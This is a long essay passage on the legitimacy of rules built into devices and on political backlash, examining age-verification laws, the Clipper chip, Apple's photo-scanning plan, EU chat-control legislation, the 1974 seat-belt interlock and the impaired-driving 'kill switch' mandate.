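As of late 2026, about half of US states require age checks for pornography sites, and *Paxton* gives other states a design they can copy with little legal risk. Britain has required such checks since July 2025. Laws that extend age checks to social media and app stores are harder to defend in US courts because they restrict access to much speech that children have a right to see. Federal courts have blocked several, including a Texas law on app stores in December 2025, though the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its social media law while a challenge continued.

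California has chosen a system closer to PICS, except that the label describes the user instead of the page. From January 2027, its Digital Age Assurance Act will require companies that make operating systems to ask for a user's age or birth date when someone sets up a device, and to pass an age bracket to apps that request it. The companies do not have to verify the answer.

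## Legitimacy: who controls a rule built into a device

Under California's age-bracket law, a teenager whose father types the wrong birth year into her new phone may find that apps treat her as a ten-year-old. The state legislature passed the rule in public and can repeal it, so what matters most to her is how quickly somebody can correct the date. With other devices, the weak point is that nobody voted for the rule, or that nobody outside the company knows what it is. The legitimacy of a built-in rule depends on four questions:

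1. Who authorized the rule, and were they entitled to decide for the people it binds?
2. Can those people see that the rule exists and what it forbids?
3. Can they contest an error soon enough for the correction to help them?
4. Can anyone change or withdraw the rule, and if so, who?

A rule can be popular and legal without being legitimate. Suppose a landlord secretly programs an apartment building's electronic locks to keep out one tenant's violent ex-husband. The lease may allow it, and the other tenants might all approve if they heard about it, but they would still have reason to ask whom else he was keeping out. The V-chip was legitimate even though most parents ignored it, because Congress had required it by an open vote and any parent could leave it switched off.

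### Do devices deserve more suspicion than laws?

Langdon Winner told his parkway story in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay in *Modern Technology* (Baker, Brooks and colleagues, 1980), an issue of the journal *Daedalus* that also carried an article co-written by Alvin Weinberg. Winner compared technical choices to legislation because both can shape how people live together for generations. His account of a tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers is a better example than the parkways. The machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. By Winner's figures, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. He did not think anyone had plotted this, but nobody had consulted the small growers or the pickers.

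Winner also argued that some technologies need a particular kind of authority to run them. An atomic bomb, for instance, needs a strict chain of command. A lock whose user doesn't have the key also needs an authority, though on a much smaller scale, because someone else must hold the key and decide when to use it.

Lawrence Lessig turned his complaint about PICS into a general theory in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. He argued that four things regulate behavior: law, social norms, markets and architecture. For example, a speed limit, a neighbor's glare, the price of gasoline and a speed bump can each slow a driver. Online, the architecture is code, and whoever writes it decides what users can do. Lessig worried that governments would use code to impose rules they would be embarrassed to pass as laws, leaving people unsure whom to blame.

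The best reply is that laws are often no easier to see or contest than rules built into devices. From 2006, a secret American court approved the bulk collection of phone records under a reading of the Patriot Act that the public learned about only in 2013. Few people read statutes, and many cannot afford a lawyer. Police officers also decide whom to stop, often with little record of their reasons. In *Technology and Social Control* (2015), the sociologist Gary Marx notes that engineered enforcement is partly an attempt to limit mistakes, corruption and discrimination by officials. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers without involving an officer who could be bribed. Published code can also be more precise than a statute, though only specialists can read it.

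This reply shows that a law is not necessarily more legitimate than a device. But the two still differ because, as Marx explains, engineers often try to make rules impossible to break. A man driving his wife to the hospital can break the speed limit and explain himself to a judge afterward. If his car cannot exceed the limit, a judge can't help him afterward. A rule that people cannot break therefore needs an override or a very fast appeal, whereas courts can often correct an ordinary law's mistakes later.

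### One lock and four keyholders

Suppose a laboratory buys a machine that makes DNA to order. A lock prevents it from making any sequence on a list of dangerous ones, and whoever has the digital key can edit the list or turn the lock off. The key can change hands without any change to the hardware or software.

| Keyholder | Who authorizes the list | Can the laboratory see it? | How the laboratory gets an error fixed | Who can change or remove the list |
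|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | The laboratory | Yes | It edits the list | The laboratory |
| The manufacturer | The manufacturer, under the sales contract | If the manufacturer publishes it | It calls customer service | The manufacturer, by a software update |
| A government | A legislature or ministry | Unless the government keeps it secret | It appeals to an agency, then a court | The government or its successor |
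| Five rival states | The states, by treaty | If the states agree to publish it | It asks its government to persuade the others | Any four of the five |

The laboratory would prefer to hold the key, but then the lock would not stop a laboratory that wanted to make a pathogen. A manufacturer with the key could correct mistakes within hours, but it could also add to the list after the sale, when switching to a competitor would be expensive, and a government could quietly order it to do so. If a government holds the key, its citizens can restrain it through courts and elections, but a foreign laboratory that imports the machine must obey a list it had no say in.

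Rival states would share the key using threshold secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a secret into parts so that a set number of them is needed to reconstruct it. This protects very well against abuse. If each of the five states independently had a 10% chance of agreeing to a particular abusive change, the chance that at least four would agree would be about 0.05%. Independence is also a more believable assumption for rivals than for allies.

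But the same arrangement can block good changes. If each state has a 90% chance of agreeing to correct a genuine error, at least four will agree 92% of the time. If mutual suspicion lowers each state's chance to 60%, the figure falls to 34%. A laboratory could wait a long time for a harmless sequence it needs for a vaccine.

### The Clipper chip

In 1991 a US Senate bill included a statement that phone companies and equipment makers should ensure the government could obtain the plain text of communications when the law allowed it. Senators dropped the passage after industry and civil-liberties groups objected. In 1993 the Clinton administration pursued the same aim with a device.

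AT&T had been preparing to sell an attachment that encrypted telephone calls. The government persuaded it to use a new chip instead, called Clipper, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. The White House announced the chip in April 1993 as a voluntary compromise. Buyers would get strong protection against eavesdroppers, and police would still be able to carry out wiretaps that a court had approved. The method, known as key escrow, worked like this:

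1. Each chip received a serial number and its own secret key during manufacture. The government split a copy of the key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to an office in the Treasury Department.
2. When two people made a secure call, their devices agreed on a new key for that call and encrypted the conversation with it.
3. Each chip also transmitted a short block of data containing its serial number and the call's key, which it had encrypted with its own secret key.
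4. Police who were wiretapping the call could use a key common to all Clipper chips to read the serial number.
5. They could then present the serial number and proof of their legal authority to the two agencies. With both parts of the chip's key, they could recover the call's key and listen.

One part of a key revealed nothing about the whole, so a corrupt official at one agency could not eavesdrop alone. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch, as did the federal investigators who would ask them for keys. Once police had a chip's key, only official procedures, not the chip itself, stopped them from decrypting its other calls, including those made after the court order had expired.

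Clipper's supporters had a serious case. American courts authorized fewer than a thousand wiretaps a year, but investigators considered them essential against organized crime. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued that unbreakable encryption would put criminals' conversations beyond the reach of any court order. Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, used 80-bit keys, while the government's existing standard cipher used 56-bit keys, so an eavesdropper trying every key would have about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many to try. Denning and four other outside experts examined Skipjack and found no significant risk that anyone would discover a shortcut.

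They had to examine the cipher on the public's behalf because it was secret. Clipper openly gave the government access, but buyers could not check whether the NSA had also added a hidden way in. NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, only two of them favorable, and the government adopted it anyway in February 1994. In a Time/CNN poll soon afterward, 80% of Americans opposed the chip once they had heard it described.

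The provisions for contesting errors were also poor. The Justice Department's escrow procedures gave no rights to people whose calls the police intercepted, and a violation of the procedures was not grounds for excluding evidence. Existing wiretap law still protected those people, but no defendant could enforce the new safeguards that the administration advertised.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the system. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the block of escrow data passed a check. Blaze showed that this check was so short that a user could try bogus blocks until one passed. The user would then have strong encryption that police could not unlock through the escrow agencies. The search took too long to be practical for most phone calls, and the flaw did not help anyone spy on Clipper's users. But it undermined the compromise, because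 the people police most wanted to hear were also the most willing to take the trouble.

The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of the AT&T devices to create a market, but few private customers bought one. The device cost over $1,000, and foreign customers had an obvious reason to avoid a phone whose keys the US government held. By 1996 the chip was effectively abandoned, though the administration spent several more years promoting systems in which private companies would hold the keys.

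Clipper's best claim to legitimacy had been that it was voluntary, since anyone who distrusted the chip could refuse to buy it. But an FBI briefing paper from early 1993 concluded that such technical solutions would work only if every encryption product included them, and that this would require legislation. When the paper became public in 1995, it gave evidence to opponents who had called the voluntary program a first step toward a mandate.

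In October 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required phone companies to build networks that police could tap. It did not require them to decrypt calls unless they had supplied the encryption and could undo it. The deadlock was therefore narrower than Clipper's supporters had assumed, since legislators were willing to preserve wiretaps but not to restrict encryption. In 2024, American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into some of the wiretap systems. Nvidia has since cited Clipper in its case against backdoors in AI chips.

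### Apple's plan to check photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) stated that the company wanted to limit the spread of CSAM and that both privacy and child-safety organizations had expressed support.

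Child-protection groups had good reason to welcome the plan. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received more than 21 million reports of suspected abuse in 2020. Facebook made about 20 million of them, and Apple made 265. Apple's customers were surely not that much less likely to share abuse images, so its low number suggests that it was missing a lot of them. The harm also continues after the abuse stops, because strangers keep sharing the pictures. In a survey of 150 survivors that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published in 2017, about 70% worried about being recognized by someone who had seen the images.

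Other companies searched for such images on their own servers, where they could look at every photo. Apple's design would reveal much less about innocent users:

1. NCMEC and other child-safety organizations would supply "hashes", numbers calculated from known abuse images. Apple's software, NeuralHash, was designed to give slightly altered copies of an image the same number.
2. Apple would encrypt the list of hashes and put it on every iPhone.
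3. Before uploading a photo, the phone would calculate its hash and compare it with the encrypted list. The phone would not learn whether they matched. It would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to the photo.
4. Apple's servers could remove the voucher's outer layer of encryption only if the photo matched. As the technology blog Educated Guesswork explains, an inner layer would remain until the account had enough matches.
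5. Apple expected to set that threshold at 30 images, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). The company could then open small copies of the matching photos.
6. A second, independent hash would screen out false matches. A person would then review the images, and Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC if they showed abuse.

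The threshold used the same kind of secret sharing as the five states' key, with the parts spread across the vouchers. Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. For a billion accounts, that would mean about one mistake in a thousand years.

The threshold makes this claim plausible. Apple reported three false matches in tests on 100 million ordinary photos. At that rate, if a billion people had 10,000 photos each, about 300,000 people would have at least one false match. If the errors were independent, about 45 would have two, and almost certainly nobody would have three, let alone the 30 needed to reach the threshold.

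But errors may not be independent, since a parent who takes 40 nearly identical photos of a child in the bath could produce 40 related errors. The figure also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software and created unrelated pictures with identical hashes. Apple had planned for this, and Educated Guesswork quotes the company's explanation that the second hash would catch images altered to cause false matches.

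The main objection was to the list, and it would have applied even if the matching had been perfect. Educated Guesswork points out that the system could search for any images, such as copies of a digital artwork. A government could demand that Apple add political images. Security expert Bruce Schneier called the plan a backdoor (*Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage*, 2021), and more than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop it.

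Apple answered that it would refuse such demands. It also planned to include only hashes that child-safety organizations in at least two countries had supplied. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple details the ways its CSAM detection system is designed to prevent misuse*, Apple would publish a fingerprint of the encrypted list, which users could compare with the fingerprint on their phones. This would be a good way to detect a special list for one person or country, but it would not show what was on the list, and Apple could not publish the images themselves. *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021), from Boston University, argues that the lack of accountability mechanisms made Apple's privacy claims "ring hollow", but that a better technical design was possible.

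The main question was how far to trust Apple's promise. Hany Farid, who helped develop the widely used matching system PhotoDNA, noted that companies had used such systems for over a decade without the feared expansion, which is real evidence against the slippery slope. However, Apple had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-linked company's servers to comply with Chinese law, so its ability to refuse a government had limits. Searching the phone itself would also remove a practical barrier to expansion. Apple intended to check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but it could have extended the search to everything on the phone with a software update.

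Apple offered users an appeal if they thought it had closed their account by mistake. But an appeal does not guarantee that a company will correct an error. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the picture as abuse. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* describes a different feature, which the company introduced that December. It blurs nude images that children receive in messages and warns the child, and parents can adjust the setting. Because the family controls the feature, it drew far less opposition, but it does nothing about adults who collect abuse images.

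In December 2022 Apple abandoned its plan to scan photos and announced that customers could encrypt their iCloud photos so that even Apple could not read them. It later explained that scanning could create new openings for attackers and lead to demands for wider surveillance. In 2024 survivors of abuse sued Apple for dropping the plan, on behalf of a possible class of 2,680 victims. Their lawsuit shows that the four questions, which concern people whom a rule binds, leave out others whom it affects. Apple's rule would not have bound the children in the photographs, but they had as much at stake as anyone and had no say when Apple introduced the plan or withdrew it.

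### The European Union's plan to scan messages

The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted legislation to decide the matter. In May 2022 it proposed a regulation that would let authorities order a service to search for known and new child abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The draft covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), this meant client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device.

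Child-protection groups argue that detection can find victims who are unable to ask for help. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note from the body that represents member governments, credits voluntary scanning with helping to identify and rescue children. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that a coalition of child-rights advocates wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of online abuse, including grooming. The wider scope matters because matching images against a list of known ones mostly finds old crimes. A new image may show a child whom someone is still abusing, and detecting grooming might prevent the abuse.

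Errors are also hardest to avoid with new images and grooming, because software has to judge the content instead of matching it to a list. If a classifier scanned a billion harmless images a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce 100,000 false alarms daily. Nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the proposal.

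Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's approach in different ways, as a note by the Council of the EU (2026) sets out. Parliament wants courts to order searches of particular users or groups when there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the orders would have to explain the right to appeal. The Council dropped compulsory detection in November 2025 and would let companies decide whether to scan. According to a leaked German report, *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), the Council's Danish chair regretted that this change would weaken the protection of children.

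Parliament's version handles authorization and appeal much better, but an order based on suspicion cannot find an abuser whom nobody suspects. Voluntary scanning can, but it lets companies decide whether to search everyone's messages. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as companies that currently scan voluntarily.

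They rely on a temporary exception to EU privacy law. In March 2026 Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exception lapsed after April 3. B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026) reports that children's organizations had called the prospect of a lapse "irresponsible". The Council then revived the proposal.

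On July 9 more members again voted to reject it than to keep it, by 314 to 276. But rejection at that stage needed an absolute majority of all members, or 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). Parliament amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and an attempt to reject the amended version also failed, by 286 votes to 276. The Council adopted it on July 23, and it will last until April 3, 2028.

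This law shows how legality differs from legitimacy. The EU followed its own rules in adopting it, but someone whose messages Meta scans can fairly object that absent members counted, in effect, as supporters. Still, the law came with safeguards that Apple's customers did not have in 2021: public votes, an expiry date, and the protection for encryption that Parliament won.

Negotiators hope to agree on the permanent regulation on December 8, 2026. In November at least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, while Parliament still wanted searches of specific users for known images only. Rudl reports that Ireland, which now chairs the Council, was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and taking the talks to party leaders, though Ireland denied having contacted them. The protection of encryption is also less secure than it looked in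 the summer. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association warns that Ireland has proposed removing the explicit guarantee for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, which could permit client-side scanning.

The temporary law will continue until 2028 if the talks fail, but voluntary scanning will become permanent if they succeed on the Council's terms. In a statement to the Council of the EU, the Netherlands welcomed the end of compulsory detection but raised the question of how permanence would affect the periodic reassessment of the rules. Supporters of scanning have to win a new vote each time a temporary law expires, whereas opponents could end a permanent law only if the Commission proposed it and both Parliament and the Council agreed.

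## Backlash and the fear of the next step

Most critics of Apple's scanning plan feared that the list of forbidden images would grow, though they had no objection to catching people who share abuse images. Such fear can defeat a mechanism that many people would accept as first proposed. Sometimes opposition also damages the aim behind the mechanism, as it did after American regulators tried to make drivers wear seat belts in 1973.

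### Telling backlash from opposition

Suppose a bill to require tip-over switches on heaters fails and nothing else changes. The bill's supporters have met opposition and lost. If annoyed legislators also bar the safety agency from regulating heaters at all, the supporters have suffered a backlash, because the prospects for heater safety are now worse than if nobody had proposed the bill.

Evidence of backlash has to show that the proposal set back its own aim, however loud the opposition was. The best evidence is that opponents responded to the proposal by removing something useful that already existed, such as a legal power, a budget or a product on sale. A downward trend afterward is weaker evidence because it may have other causes. Delay is weaker still, unless similar proposals that few people opposed moved faster.

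### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s no American state required adults to wear seat belts, and Marist Poll puts belt use at 11% to 14%. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal car-safety standards, turned to a device to make people buckle up without such a law. From August 1973 it required an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. According to Automotive Fleet, the rule covered all new cars without airbags or other automatic protection, which was nearly all new cars at the time.

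The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that the engine would start only if the driver was in the seat and the belts were either latched or pulled more than four inches from their usual stowed position. NHTSA hoped this would defeat two tricks drivers had used against earlier warning buzzers: fastening the belt permanently behind the seat and tying a knot to keep it from retracting. But a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could trigger its sensor and keep the car from starting.

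The interlock got many people to wear seat belts. The blog Just A Car Guy (2019) reports belt use of 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer, and 59% in 1974 models. But drivers hated it. Jerry Mashaw, a historian of car-safety regulation, says Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", in which President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor fired. In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or warning buzzers that lasted longer than eight seconds, and even from letting carmakers use interlocks to meet a safety standard.

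The backlash extended to the buzzers NHTSA had required before it tried the interlock, and it left the agency with less power than it had at the start. In 1998, the National Academies recount, petitioners asked NHTSA to require stronger inducements of kinds that the 1974 law had not named. American belt use had reached only 75% by 2002, compared with 90% to 95% in Canada, Australia and several northern European countries. The law still restricted NHTSA in 2004, and Congress did not loosen the restrictions until 2012. When General Motors brought back an interlock in 2015, it sold the system only to fleets. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a much gentler design, which kept an unbelted driver from shifting into gear for only 30 seconds.

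It is less clear that the episode reduced belt use. A survey later in the 1970s, reported by Automotive Fleet, found that 29.2% of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21.1% in 1976 models, which had no interlock. Overall use had fallen from 25% to about 20% in three years. Anger at the interlock might explain the fall, but the interlock might also have raised use only temporarily, until owners disconnected it and went back to their old habits.

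Belt laws eventually raised belt use, as the interlock was meant to, and the threat of a different device helped end the deadlock of 1973. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, ruled that carmakers would have to install airbags or automatic belts unless states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by 1989. Carmakers that wanted to avoid airbags promptly lobbied for belt laws. New York passed the first that year, and national belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to about 42% in 1987. It is now around 91%, and every state except New Hampshire requires adults to wear belts.

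A commentator in The Detroit Bureau blames the rejection of the interlock for about 175,000 unnecessary deaths over 35 years, or 5,000 a year. The annual figure is plausible for the early 1980s, when few people wore belts, but too high for the whole period, because by the late 1990s seat-belt laws had pushed belt use past the 59% that the interlock achieved when it was new.

### How one step can make another likelier

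The interlock's critics disliked what it did on the day they bought the car. With devices such as Clipper and Apple's scanner, people worried more about later uses. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, gave the most useful analysis of such worries. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, counts as a slippery slope any case where a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will make a decision you oppose. His main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation, which could happen in several ways:

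- **Lower cost:** the government would know which homes to search.
- **Legal power:** a judge might treat an entry in the register as grounds for a search warrant.
- **Changed attitudes:** people might come to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants.
- **Tolerance of small changes:** voters might ignore each modest step until the steps added up to something close to confiscation.
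- **Political power:** a tiresome registration process might discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation.
- **Momentum:** a victory on registration might help gun-control campaigners win the next fight.

Volokh finds only lower cost and legal power fairly plausible as ways for one gun restriction to lead to another. He also describes how weak enforcement can lead to harsher enforcement, because some people who never wanted a rule dislike seeing others flout it even more.

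Lower cost matters most for devices, because once a device is installed, later control is cheap. Volokh illustrates this with a plan to put police cameras on street lamps. In his example, 20% of the public opposes any cameras, 20% wants cameras without face recognition, and 60% wants cameras with it. Of the people who like cameras in either form, 30% think they cost too much, and a proposal needs 55% support to pass.

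| Proposal | Calculation | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras with face recognition, starting from nothing | 70% of 60% | 42% | Fails |
| Cameras without face recognition | 70% of 80% | 56% | Passes |
| Adding face recognition once the cameras are up | All of the 60% | 60% | Passes |

In this example, the cameras remove the objection about money, which makes face recognition possible even though nobody changes their mind about privacy. The people who wanted cameras without face recognition supplied the votes needed to install them, and they would have done better to vote no at the start.

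In the same example, one remedy would be for the government to buy cameras that cannot run face recognition, so that adding it later would mean paying for new ones. A promise not to add it would be much weaker, because a later government could break the promise without spending anything.

### When the fear is sound

A slippery-slope argument depends on whether other voters, judges and officials will stop at the first step. People often reply that the two steps are plainly different, but that does not show that others will act on the difference. Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power the first step would give the government, and what those would make easier or less expensive. The fear is sound if difficulty or expense now holds back the second step and enough people already want it. It is unsound if the second step is already easy and inexpensive, or if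 most people oppose it on principle and would continue to.

Even a well-founded fear of the next step has to be weighed against the benefit of the first. If a voter thinks cameras would do 10 units of good and face recognition 100 units of harm, she should oppose the cameras only if they raise the chance of face recognition by more than 10 percentage points. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that one step can make another more likely without making it very likely.

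Advocates' statements of intent are poor guides to what follows, whether they promise to stop at one measure or plan to go further. Volokh's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favored a total gun ban and saw the federal ban on assault weapons as a way to "desensitize the public" first. This was the kind of plan gun owners feared, but the assault weapons ban expired in 2004, no national handgun ban followed, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects keeping a handgun at home.

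Reassurances can fail too. A health official in Princeton, New Jersey, said in 1993 that restrictions on cigarette machines were not a slippery slope to a total ban on smoking in public places. Volokh, in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, notes that her commission later banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. But many towns did the same as evidence about secondhand smoke accumulated, so the restrictions on cigarette machines may have played no part in the ban.

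*Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* argues that slippery-slope arguments defeat themselves. They assume that people are bad at sticking to distinctions. If so, people will also be bad at telling good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, and should not use them at all. This is a fair warning against using such arguments loosely, but it has little force against the camera example, where the argument depends on counting votes.

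Volokh calls it a "slippery slope inefficiency" when a measure that a majority may like in itself fails because some swing voters fear what comes next. He proposed that a firm constitutional right could help, because gun owners who trusted the courts to prevent confiscation could risk accepting milder rules. The 2008 Heller ruling came close to testing this. It did not noticeably calm the people who threatened a Maryland dealer over a smart gun six years later. But they feared New Jersey's trigger mandate, which might have survived in court because it left handguns legal.

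### The car "kill switch"

In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology in new cars that would stop drunk people from driving. The order is section 24220 of a large infrastructure law, and NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) quotes its main terms. The system must work passively, meaning that the driver doesn't have to do anything such as blow into a tube. It must do at least one of two things:

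1. Monitor the driver's performance, accurately identify whether the driver may be impaired, and if so "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".
2. Accurately detect whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit of 0.08, and prevent or limit operation if it is too high.

There is a strong case for requiring new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving. In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or higher, about 30% of all road deaths. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which campaigned for the law requiring the technology, says it could save more than 10,000 lives a year, though it would have to be in nearly every car and work nearly every time to do so.

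Opponents call it a kill switch. The law does not empower the government to disable cars remotely, although the Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) claims that it does. The car itself would make the decision, and the requirement does not call for a connection to anyone outside it. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports, in *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*, have both tried to correct the rumor.

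Volokh's questions help separate the weak version of the fear from the better one. Remote shutdown doesn't need this law, since General Motors has been able to slow stolen cars remotely since 2009, so the mandate would do little to make it cheaper. The law would add to every new car a sensor that assesses the driver and a means of acting on that assessment. It covers "impaired" driving, not just drunk driving, and NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an early request for public comment, also covered drowsiness and distraction. The agency could thus extend the rule beyond alcohol without another vote in Congress. The section also doesn't limit what carmakers may do with the data. Representative Michael Cloud of Texas, who objects to treating every law-abiding driver "as a suspect", has a stronger argument than people who warn that officials will control cars remotely.

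Errors are a more immediate problem. NHTSA warned that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes annually. That looks too low if the system checks every trip, because Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and 0.1% of those is 227 million. This is about one mistake a year for every licensed driver, and nearly all of them would affect sober people. The agency also cites an estimate of 127 million drunk-driving episodes in 2020. At 99.9% accuracy, about 64% of the drivers the system stopped would be sober (227 million out of 354 million). NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to that accuracy.

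NHTSA was supposed to issue a final rule by November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. It received more than 3,000 comments on its 2024 notice. Its February 2026 report gave no date for a rule, and in August it was seeking approval for research on a dashboard warning light. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that the agency had not formally proposed a rule as of late October. Since the law gives carmakers at least two years to comply with a final rule, no car will need the technology before about 2029.

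We can infer little about the opposition from these delays, because NHTSA is late with almost everything. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 it had completed six, all late. Automatic emergency braking has no comparable movement against it, yet NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to move carmakers' deadline from 2029 to 2031, as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

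Votes in Congress are better evidence of opposition. The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2023) reports the House's first refusal to defund the mandate, by 229 votes to 201. The House refused again on January 22, 2026, by a wider margin of 268 to 164. Carscoops' *Congress Keeps Car Kill Switch Alive* counts 57 Republicans among the 268.

Then on June 3 the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for an amendment to block implementation. Cloud offered it with another Republican and a Democrat. *Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) states that the amendment preserves money for driver-safety research. In *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*, Moran (2026) quotes MADD's chief executive, Stacey Stewart, calling it "a victory for years of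 inaccurate claims". The vote will not change the law unless both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

So far the mandate has met heavy opposition, but a backlash has not been proven. Losing the mandate would only undo what the 2021 law added, and the research that NHTSA and the car industry began in 2008 continues. It would become a backlash if Congress took away powers that NHTSA had before 2021, much as it cut the agency's powers in 1974, or if carmakers shelved sensors they would otherwise have sold voluntarily. An insurers' safety institute plans to count features against impaired driving toward its top award by 2030, and carmakers' response should show whether they have lost interest.

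### Four conditions for backlash

The two car cases suggest four conditions that make backlash more likely:

1. The device can fail a lawful user at a bad moment.
2. It arrives by mandate.
3. Someone can extend its use without a new vote.
4. Its critics can name it in two words.

The airbag is a useful comparison. Carmakers fought it for most of two decades, but by about 1990 they were advertising it. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring front airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year, and no movement arose to repeal it. Breath-test interlocks for convicted drunk drivers are another good comparison, because they keep a car from starting, as the 1974 seat-belt interlock did.

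| Device | Fails lawful users | Mandate | Extension without a vote | Hostile name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 seat-belt interlock | Often, in everyday use | Yes, for a device few had tried | Difficult | None that lasted | Congress banned it and restricted buzzers |
| Impaired-driving technology | Often, at current accuracy | Yes, before a product existed | Yes | "Kill switch" | Opposition; no rule yet |
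| Breath-test interlock | Sometimes, but only after a conviction | Yes, for offenders | Difficult | None that lasted | Growing use |
| Airbag from about 1990 | Rarely, but sometimes fatally | Yes, for a device already on sale | Yes, and it happened | None that lasted | Wide acceptance |

The airbag's failures were far worse than the interlock's. Airbags killed nearly 300 Americans between 1990 and 2008, many of them children, in crashes they would probably otherwise have survived. Regulators responded by allowing weaker airbags and off switches, and the requirement stayed. Most drivers never saw an airbag fail, whereas anyone who put groceries on the front seat could experience the interlock's failure. The political response therefore seems to depend more on how often people experience a failure than on how serious it is.

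Backlash also depends on whom the mechanism inconveniences. MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) credits breath-test interlocks with stopping that many attempts to drive drunk. These devices must sometimes stop sober drivers too, but few voters expect to have one in their own car.

A mandate alone doesn't produce backlash either, since the airbag was also mandated. But by 1991, millions of people owned a car with an airbag and knew that it didn't interfere with them. The interlock appeared in every showroom after about six months' notice. Congress mandated impaired-driving technology before anyone could buy it, as New Jersey did with smart guns. The condition would predict backlash better if it were "a mandate arrives before people know the product".

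The possibility that a mechanism will be extended to other uses is a worse predictor of backlash. The computer that fires an airbag was also a convenient place to record a car's speed and braking before a crash, and police and insurers began using the recordings. This is the slippery slope Volokh describes, in which equipment installed for one purpose makes another purpose cheaper to pursue. Congress responded in 2015 by declaring that the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and the airbag remained popular. The interlock had little potential for extension but provoked a backlash anyway. Extension probably matters most when people already distrust whoever would control it, as they distrusted the NSA over Clipper.

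A hostile name is the hardest condition to judge, because a nickname may spread as a result of opposition instead of causing it. "Kill switch" is effective partly because it is half true, since the car would not start. Critics of controls on AI chips now use the same phrase. An experiment could measure the nickname's effect by giving everyone the same description of a device, adding the nickname for half of them, and comparing support.

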